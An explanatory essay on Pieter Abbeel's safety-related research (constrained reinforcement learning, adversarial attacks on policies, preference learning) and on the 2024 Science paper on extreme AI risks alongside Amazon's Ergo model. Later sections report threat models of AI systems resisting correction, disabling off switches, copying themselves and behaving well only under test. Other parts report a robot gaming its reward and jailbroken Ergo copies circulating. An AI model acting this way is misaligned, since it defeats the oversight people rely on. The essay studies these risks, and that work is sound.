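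Defining safety as the ability to return works well for a lone rover but poorly for a machine that works near people, because a robot can run over someone's foot and still be able to return. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the definition forbids good irreversible actions, such as a robot cook cracking an egg. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which tested a rover near an inescapable crater, concludes that a system needs both a way back and a separate safety condition. Moldovan and Abbeel's method already allowed for such a condition, since it can also cap the probability of leaving a set of states that someone has marked as safe.

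### A limit on harm

The cyclist's reward function put a price on danger, at fifty points for a near miss. If the price is too low she will ride recklessly, and if it is too high she may never leave the house. Constrained reinforcement learning lets her set a limit instead, such as getting to work as fast as possible with an average of at most one near miss a year. In symbols, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

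where π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. Both totals discount later moments slightly.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which Abbeel co-wrote, showed how hard it can be to choose the right penalty for unsafe behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot received a fixed penalty for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot left the area far too much, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The paper's algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), recalculates the penalty at every training step. It is also meant to keep the robot within the safety limit throughout training, because a real robot can do damage while it is still learning.

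CPO extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Abbeel introduced with Schulman, Levine and colleagues in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). A training algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the current policy's average. But its data come from situations that the current policy visits, so the estimates become unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently. TRPO therefore chooses the most promising policy within a "trust region" around the current one. It measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities. The CPO experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.01 per update. If a policy chose between two actions 50–50 in every situation, one update could shift the choice to about 57–43.

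CPO adds the cost limit as a second condition. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the new policy π that will

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL ≤ δ.

A is the advantage in reward, A_C is the same quantity for cost, γ is the discount factor and δ is now the size of the trust region. Under the first condition, the current cost plus the predicted change must stay within the limit.

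Solving this exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters would take too long. For a small step, CPO treats the reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the divergence as a quadratic one. With a single cost limit, a computer can solve this simplified problem directly. CPO then shrinks the proposed step until estimates from the collected data satisfy both conditions. If the policy is already over the limit and no allowed step would bring it back, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

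Achiam and colleagues proved how far an exact solution of the problem can exceed the limit:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

The number ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. In the experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, so the permitted excess was about 5,600 times ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the policy could exceed a limit of 10 by 56. The proof shows that smaller steps lead to smaller violations, but the guarantee is very weak at these settings. The practical algorithm also only approximates the problem that the proof covers, so the case for CPO depends on its experiments.

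In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running round a wide circle but had to stay in a narrow strip through the middle. The four-legged robot's circle had a radius of 10, and the strip extended 3 units to either side of the centre. Each moment outside the strip counted as 1 towards a limit of 10. In another task, a robot gained 10 points for each apple it picked up, while each bomb it picked up counted as 1 towards a limit. The limit for the simplest robot was 0.1, or about one bomb in ten runs.

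CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly on it for the simplest robot. TRPO, trained without the limit, exceeded it. A rival method, which adjusted its penalty gradually, usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In the circle task, its four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training, when its costs rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. In most tasks, the team had added a predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the cost to leave a margin for error, but CPO nearly met the limit without this addition.

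Even when CPO works, it limits only the average cost across runs. A robot that does no harm in nine runs and incurs a cost of 100 in the tenth meets a limit of 10. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), CPO's average cost was 16.75, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 53 or more and the worst hundredth had costs of 73 or more. *Saute RL* proposes a method that aims to keep almost every run within the limit. In the same task, its average cost was 0.22 and it earned only slightly less reward.

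The limit also covers only the costs that someone has specified. A constraint to avoid bombs does not make a robot avoid a cat, and a designer who forgets about lava when writing a reward, as in inverse reward design, can as easily forget it when writing a cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the alignment problem elsewhere. They reply that a system can learn costs from people just as it learns rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets would. That seems plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture.

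### Simpler methods do better

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for testing whether systems can stay within limits as they learn. It has 18 tasks with safety requirements, in which one of three robots must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every run, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

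Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, essentially the kind that CPO had outperformed in 2017. These methods train the policy to maximise J − λJ_C, raising the penalty weight λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, each unsafe step cost 1 and the cost limit was 25. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. PPO was trained without a limit, and its score on both measures was set to 1.

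| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.240 | 0.026 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising and attributed it to approximation errors in CPO. One of those colleagues, Achiam, had led the work on CPO, so he was reporting a result unfavorable to his own algorithm. The comparison put CPO at a slight disadvantage because the team left out the predicted-risk margin from 2017, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

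The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost most of the reward. On the hardest robot, the four-legged Doggo, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty got a reward of 0.0 on the same scale. A robot that achieves nothing can easily stay within its limits, so these results don't show that anyone had solved safe and useful walking. CPO did receive some reward on Doggo, but it exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

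Lagrangian methods also have the weakness that the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explained why in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The usual rule adds a fraction of the current excess to λ at every step, so λ reflects the sum of past excesses. It is still small when the cost first crosses the limit, and it peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit. The high λ keeps pushing the cost down, so the cost falls too far, λ shrinks and the cycle starts again.

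Engineers know this rule as integral control. Their standard improvement is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, like those used in many industrial machines. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the penalty weight:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running sum of Δ, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last step, or zero if the cost fell. Each K value sets the strength of one term. The proportional term, K_P · Δ, reacts to a violation at once and fades as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term, K_D · ∂, reacts when the cost rises, even if it is still below the limit. For example, let the limit be 25, K_P and K_D be 0.1, and K_I be 0.01.

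| Current cost | λ, integral term only | λ, all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 24, up from 20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30, up from 24 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 25, down from 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The full controller starts to counteract the cost while it is still below the limit, does so much more strongly once the cost exceeds the limit, and eases off when the violation ends.

In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced violations across a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone could also stop the swings, but it made the penalty jump between extremes, and the robot earned less. The derivative term kept the cost from overshooting and slowed its approach to the limit, which would give people monitoring a real system more time to intervene. However, *Saute RL* tuned the PID method at length and found no significant difference from TRPO with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, so the benefit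 may depend on the task and the algorithm.

A policy with a good average score or a low average cost in tests can still fail when an attacker looks for situations that break it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot, Abbeel and colleagues attacked policies trained with three algorithms, including TRPO, to play four Atari games. They altered each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most disrupted the policy's choice of action. That change is so small that it disappears when a computer stores the picture in the usual 8-bit format, yet in many cases it cut the score by half or more. In Pong, a policy that had been about to hit the ball missed it. Changes designed against another policy for the same game often worked too, though less well, so attackers didn't need access to the policy itself.

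### Correcting a system by choosing between clips

A cost is hard to write down for the same reasons a reward is. People often find it easier to watch two attempts and say which is better. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a neural network could learn a reward from such choices, but the method needed a lot of human time. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aimed to reduce that time.

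PEBBLE shows a person two short clips of the system's behaviour, σ⁰ and σ¹, and asks which is better. It assumes that the probability of choosing σ¹ is

P(σ¹ preferred) = exp(R¹) / (exp(R⁰) + exp(R¹)),

where R⁰ and R¹ are the total rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 3, the person should choose the second clip about 73% of the time. PEBBLE adjusts a neural network's estimate of the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and trains the policy on that estimate. It then asks about new clips, usually pairs for which the network's prediction is close to 50–50, and repeats the process.

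An untrained robot only twitches, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. PEBBLE therefore has the robot practise before a person compares any clips. During this practice, the robot gets no reward for the task but earns points for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which gives the person a variety of movements to compare.

PEBBLE also saves effort by reusing old experience. Each stored moment has a reward that the network calculated at the time, which goes out of date once the network learns from the person's new choices. Earlier methods avoided this problem by learning only from fresh data, so they had to collect far more of it. PEBBLE keeps the old data and recalculates all its rewards whenever the network changes. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and the practice phase improved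 it further.

In most experiments, the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these choices, PEBBLE learned three kinds of walking and running as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The 2017 approach, which the team rebuilt with PPO, was given up to 2,100 choices but performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

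Simpler goals required far fewer human choices. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 choices and a four-legged one learned to wave a front leg from 200, with each behaviour taking at most an hour of a person's time. In the test most relevant to safety, a two-legged robot trained on a standard hand-written reward achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg. Another robot learned to walk on both legs after 200 human choices.

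These human teachers were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted and could see the fault in a one-second clip. Human choices can correct only what people notice, so a system whose mistakes take an hour to appear, or an expert to recognise, would need a different kind of feedback.

Abbeel's group later used human feedback to train models that generate text and images. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel trained a language model on answers labelled in words as better or worse, so that a user could then ask for the better kind. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), which Abbeel co-wrote, trained a reward model on people's judgements of whether pictures matched their descriptions, then used it to improve the image generator.

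Trust regions have also returned in language model training. Developers commonly use PPO, which replaces TRPO's explicit limit on each step with a cruder rule called clipping. *TROLL* (2025) restores an explicit limit on how far the model's probabilities for the next piece of text can move in one step, and reports that this makes training more stable and more successful than clipping. Unlike CPO's second condition, this limit does not cap the harm that the model's answers may do.

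## What has Abbeel said about extreme AI risks, and what does he lead at Amazon?

In May 2024, Abbeel and 24 co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that companies may soon build AI systems that people cannot control, and that neither researchers nor governments are ready (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*). The co-authors include Dragan and Russell, who also wrote the off-switch paper with him, as well as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

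As a co-author, Abbeel endorsed the paper's text, but the paper gives no probability of disaster, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks one is. Its 25 authors call it a consensus paper, but the consensus is only among them, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise and how to manage them.

### How people could lose control

The argument starts with the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the best models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplying the three rates gives roughly a tenfold annual increase in the effective computing power used to train the largest models. This estimate is rough, partly because the figure for algorithms comes from research on computer vision.

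Abbeel and his co-authors also thought companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held about $114 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Abbeel and his co-authors did not claim to know when AI would outperform people across many critical domains, but wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that it would happen in this decade or the next.

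Someone might deliberately give such a system a harmful goal. A well-meaning developer could also do so by accident, if the training reward leaves out something the developer cares about or if the system later encounters a situation that training never covered. The robot that encountered lava after training on dirt and grass had both problems.

A system with the wrong goal might then resist correction. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself to other servers or plant security flaws in the software it helps to write. Bengio and colleagues cite *The Off-Switch Game*, which Abbeel co-wrote, when they suggest that a system might try to avoid human intervention. The paper shows why a machine that is sure of its goal would have an incentive to disable its off switch, but it offers no evidence that a real system could do so. For evidence of that ability,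 Bengio and colleagues point to AI's progress in hacking, persuasion and planning, and to computer worms, which have no intelligence but have spread and evaded detection for decades.

People might also give control away. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that still pays people to check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Armies and governments face similar pressure. This part of the argument depends only on ordinary competition, so it applies even if machines never scheme. But an organisation that delegates too much can often take the work back, and the paper doesn't explain in detail why the handover would become permanent. It nevertheless concludes that an irreversible loss of control could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

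A common criticism of warnings like this is that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues reply that society must address both present and future harms, and that the two often have similar causes and solutions. This is convincing for some of their proposals, such as legal liability, which would help someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased system as well as the victims of a future catastrophe. It is less convincing for research budgets, since a team that spends a year testing whether models can copy themselves can't spend that year on bias. Bengio and colleagues do, however, include reducing bias among their research priorities.

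### What the paper demands

By the authors' estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The research they have in mind includes:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers
- making systems behave predictably in new situations
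- understanding how large models work internally
- testing for dangerous abilities, and for any tendency to use them
- defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

Bengio and colleagues do not explain why the share should be a third or how to count it. Training a chat assistant on people's preferences can make it safer and more useful, so a company could classify that work either way. Without an accounting rule, a company could meet the target by relabelling existing work.

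Their proposals for governments are meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. Someone who expects little progress can therefore accept the rules while expecting few restrictions. Governments would scrutinize the few most powerful systems most closely and place few requirements on small and predictable models.

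Developers of the most powerful systems would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are within acceptable limits. The developer of a coding model, for example, might have to list the ways the model could help a hacker, describe the safeguards against each, and show why the remaining risk is small enough. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, employ experts to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work in a similar way.

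This demand may be stricter than it looks. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. A model might also behave well only because it is being tested. If tests have these limits, nobody can yet make a sound safety case for a highly capable system without leaving a very large safety margin, and the requirement would act as a ban until the science improves. Bengio and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that "extreme governance measures" would be necessary if ensuring safety remained too difficult.

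They also want outside auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development. The auditors would have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and could train it further to see what it might become. Developers would have to report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments would prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, require protection against hackers working for other states, and halt development or deployment when worrying abilities appeared.

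Since laws take time, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asks companies to publish "if-then" commitments immediately, naming specific dangerous abilities and the safety measures the company will take if it finds them in a model. The paper says independent experts should examine these commitments, and regulators could then turn the best into rules for all companies.

### His interests, and a statement without his name

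The paper discloses that Abbeel was a co-founder of Covariant and an investment partner at AIX Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups. Several co-authors also declared company positions. Two months before publication, Covariant had announced RFM-1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on text, images, video and robot data. Rules for the world's most powerful AI systems would affect Abbeel's later job much more directly than his work at Covariant, which made warehouse robots and was not their main target.

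In 2023, a year before the *Science* paper, many AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. All three of Abbeel's co-authors on the off-switch paper signed, as did his former student John Schulman and at least 15 of his 24 co-authors on the *Science* paper.

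Abbeel's name is not on a short list of signatories from May 2023 or a much longer one from October 2024. He may still have signed, because even the longer list may be incomplete. If he didn't sign, that wouldn't show that he disagreed, particularly since the paper he did sign mentions extinction as a possible outcome.

### From warehouse robots to Ergo

In August 2024, three months after the paper came out, Amazon hired Abbeel, his co-founders Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, and about a quarter of Covariant's staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robot models. In December 2025 it chose Abbeel to lead its research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The group is part of an organisation run by Peter DeSantis. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, describes DeSantis as the head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence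 unit.

On 1 December 2026 the group, Amazon Frontier Model Research, released Ergo, a language model for programming and office work. Ergo has open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Gillin (2026) explains in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that the model has 1.1 trillion of these numbers but uses only 55 billion at a time. The group published the announcement under its collective name, and DeSantis promoted the model on stage, so the launch is better evidence of the group's work than of Abbeel's own decisions.

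Ergo is the kind of system the *Science* paper was concerned with, because it works towards a goal for a long time without help. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo wrote a complete chess program from a 31-word request and sorted through a weekend's customer-support email with no human input. On Amazon's own programming test, it takes an average of 14.3 minutes and costs an average of $1.41 per task. The table compares its scores with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Higher scores are better.

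| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's internal programming test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's internal test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public programming test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

It is debatable whether Ergo belongs among the few systems for which the paper proposed the strictest rules. Amazon calls it a "frontier open-weights model", and it beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but it scores about a third as high as Opus 5.5 on very long tasks, which are a better guide to autonomy. DeSantis said it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but ahead of the best from a few months earlier. Because the field moves so fast, a rule that covered only the best models would soon exclude models as capable as those it was written for.

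### Amazon's promises beside the paper's demands

Amazon comes closest to the paper's recommendations in its use of if-then commitments. In 2025 it published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which covers three dangers: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Amazon set a critical threshold for each and committed to testing models before release. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards or pause deployment. The framework does not cover two abilities on the paper's list, copying itself without help and persuading people on a large scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave feedback while Amazon was writing the framework. This is some of the outside scrutiny the paper asked for, although advising on a policy is different from checking that a company follows it.

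Amazon has done part of what the paper recommended on audits. In its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it reported that outside firms and academics help to attack its models to find weaknesses, including in weapons-related areas. The OECD's *Amazon Nova Premier*, a catalogue entry on one of the company's earlier models, names Nemesys Insights as an outside assessor of weapons risks. But a company that hires its own testers can choose what they test, whereas the paper called for regulators to guarantee auditors deep access from the beginning.

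Amazon has also published safety evaluations of particular Nova models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) followed an earlier report on Nova Premier. These evaluations could provide evidence for a safety case, but they only test whether a model has crossed one of Amazon's thresholds. A safety case must also include arguments that the thresholds are in the right place and that the tests would have caught the danger.

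The paper also called for developers to register key information about their training data with regulators. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* from December 2025 credited Amazon for disclosing how it acquires data for Nova, which comes from licensed, proprietary, open-source and public sources. This disclosure is useful to the public but far less detailed than a regulator would need.

The one-third target is harder to check. Herrera (2026) reports in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that Amazon expected $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. That figure covers things like data centres, not research, so it can't be used to work out what share of AI research goes to safety. Only governments can create the power to halt a dangerous model, and under Amazon's own framework, the company decides whether to pause.

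The Nova evaluations don't resolve any questions about Ergo. Amazon's commitment to test before release should cover Ergo, but the benchmark scores don't show whether the company ran those tests or published the results. Even a good result for Nova would not carry over to Ergo. If Amazon discovers a problem in a model that runs only on its own computers, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can't do either to a copy of Ergo that someone has already downloaded.

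The licence forbids users from deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards and requires human oversight when they use the model for important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. But KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article published the day after the launch, reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating. The licence may give Amazon grounds to sue people who use these versions, but it gives Amazon no way to shut them down. The model's size offers some protection, because even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the latest data-centre processors. An individual couldn't run it on a laptop, but a criminal group could run it on a rented server.

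Ergo's open weights meet one of the paper's demands unusually well, because any researcher with the hardware can now examine the model's internal workings and train it further to look for hidden abilities. But Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to have this access from the start of development, when a worrying discovery could still have stopped the release.
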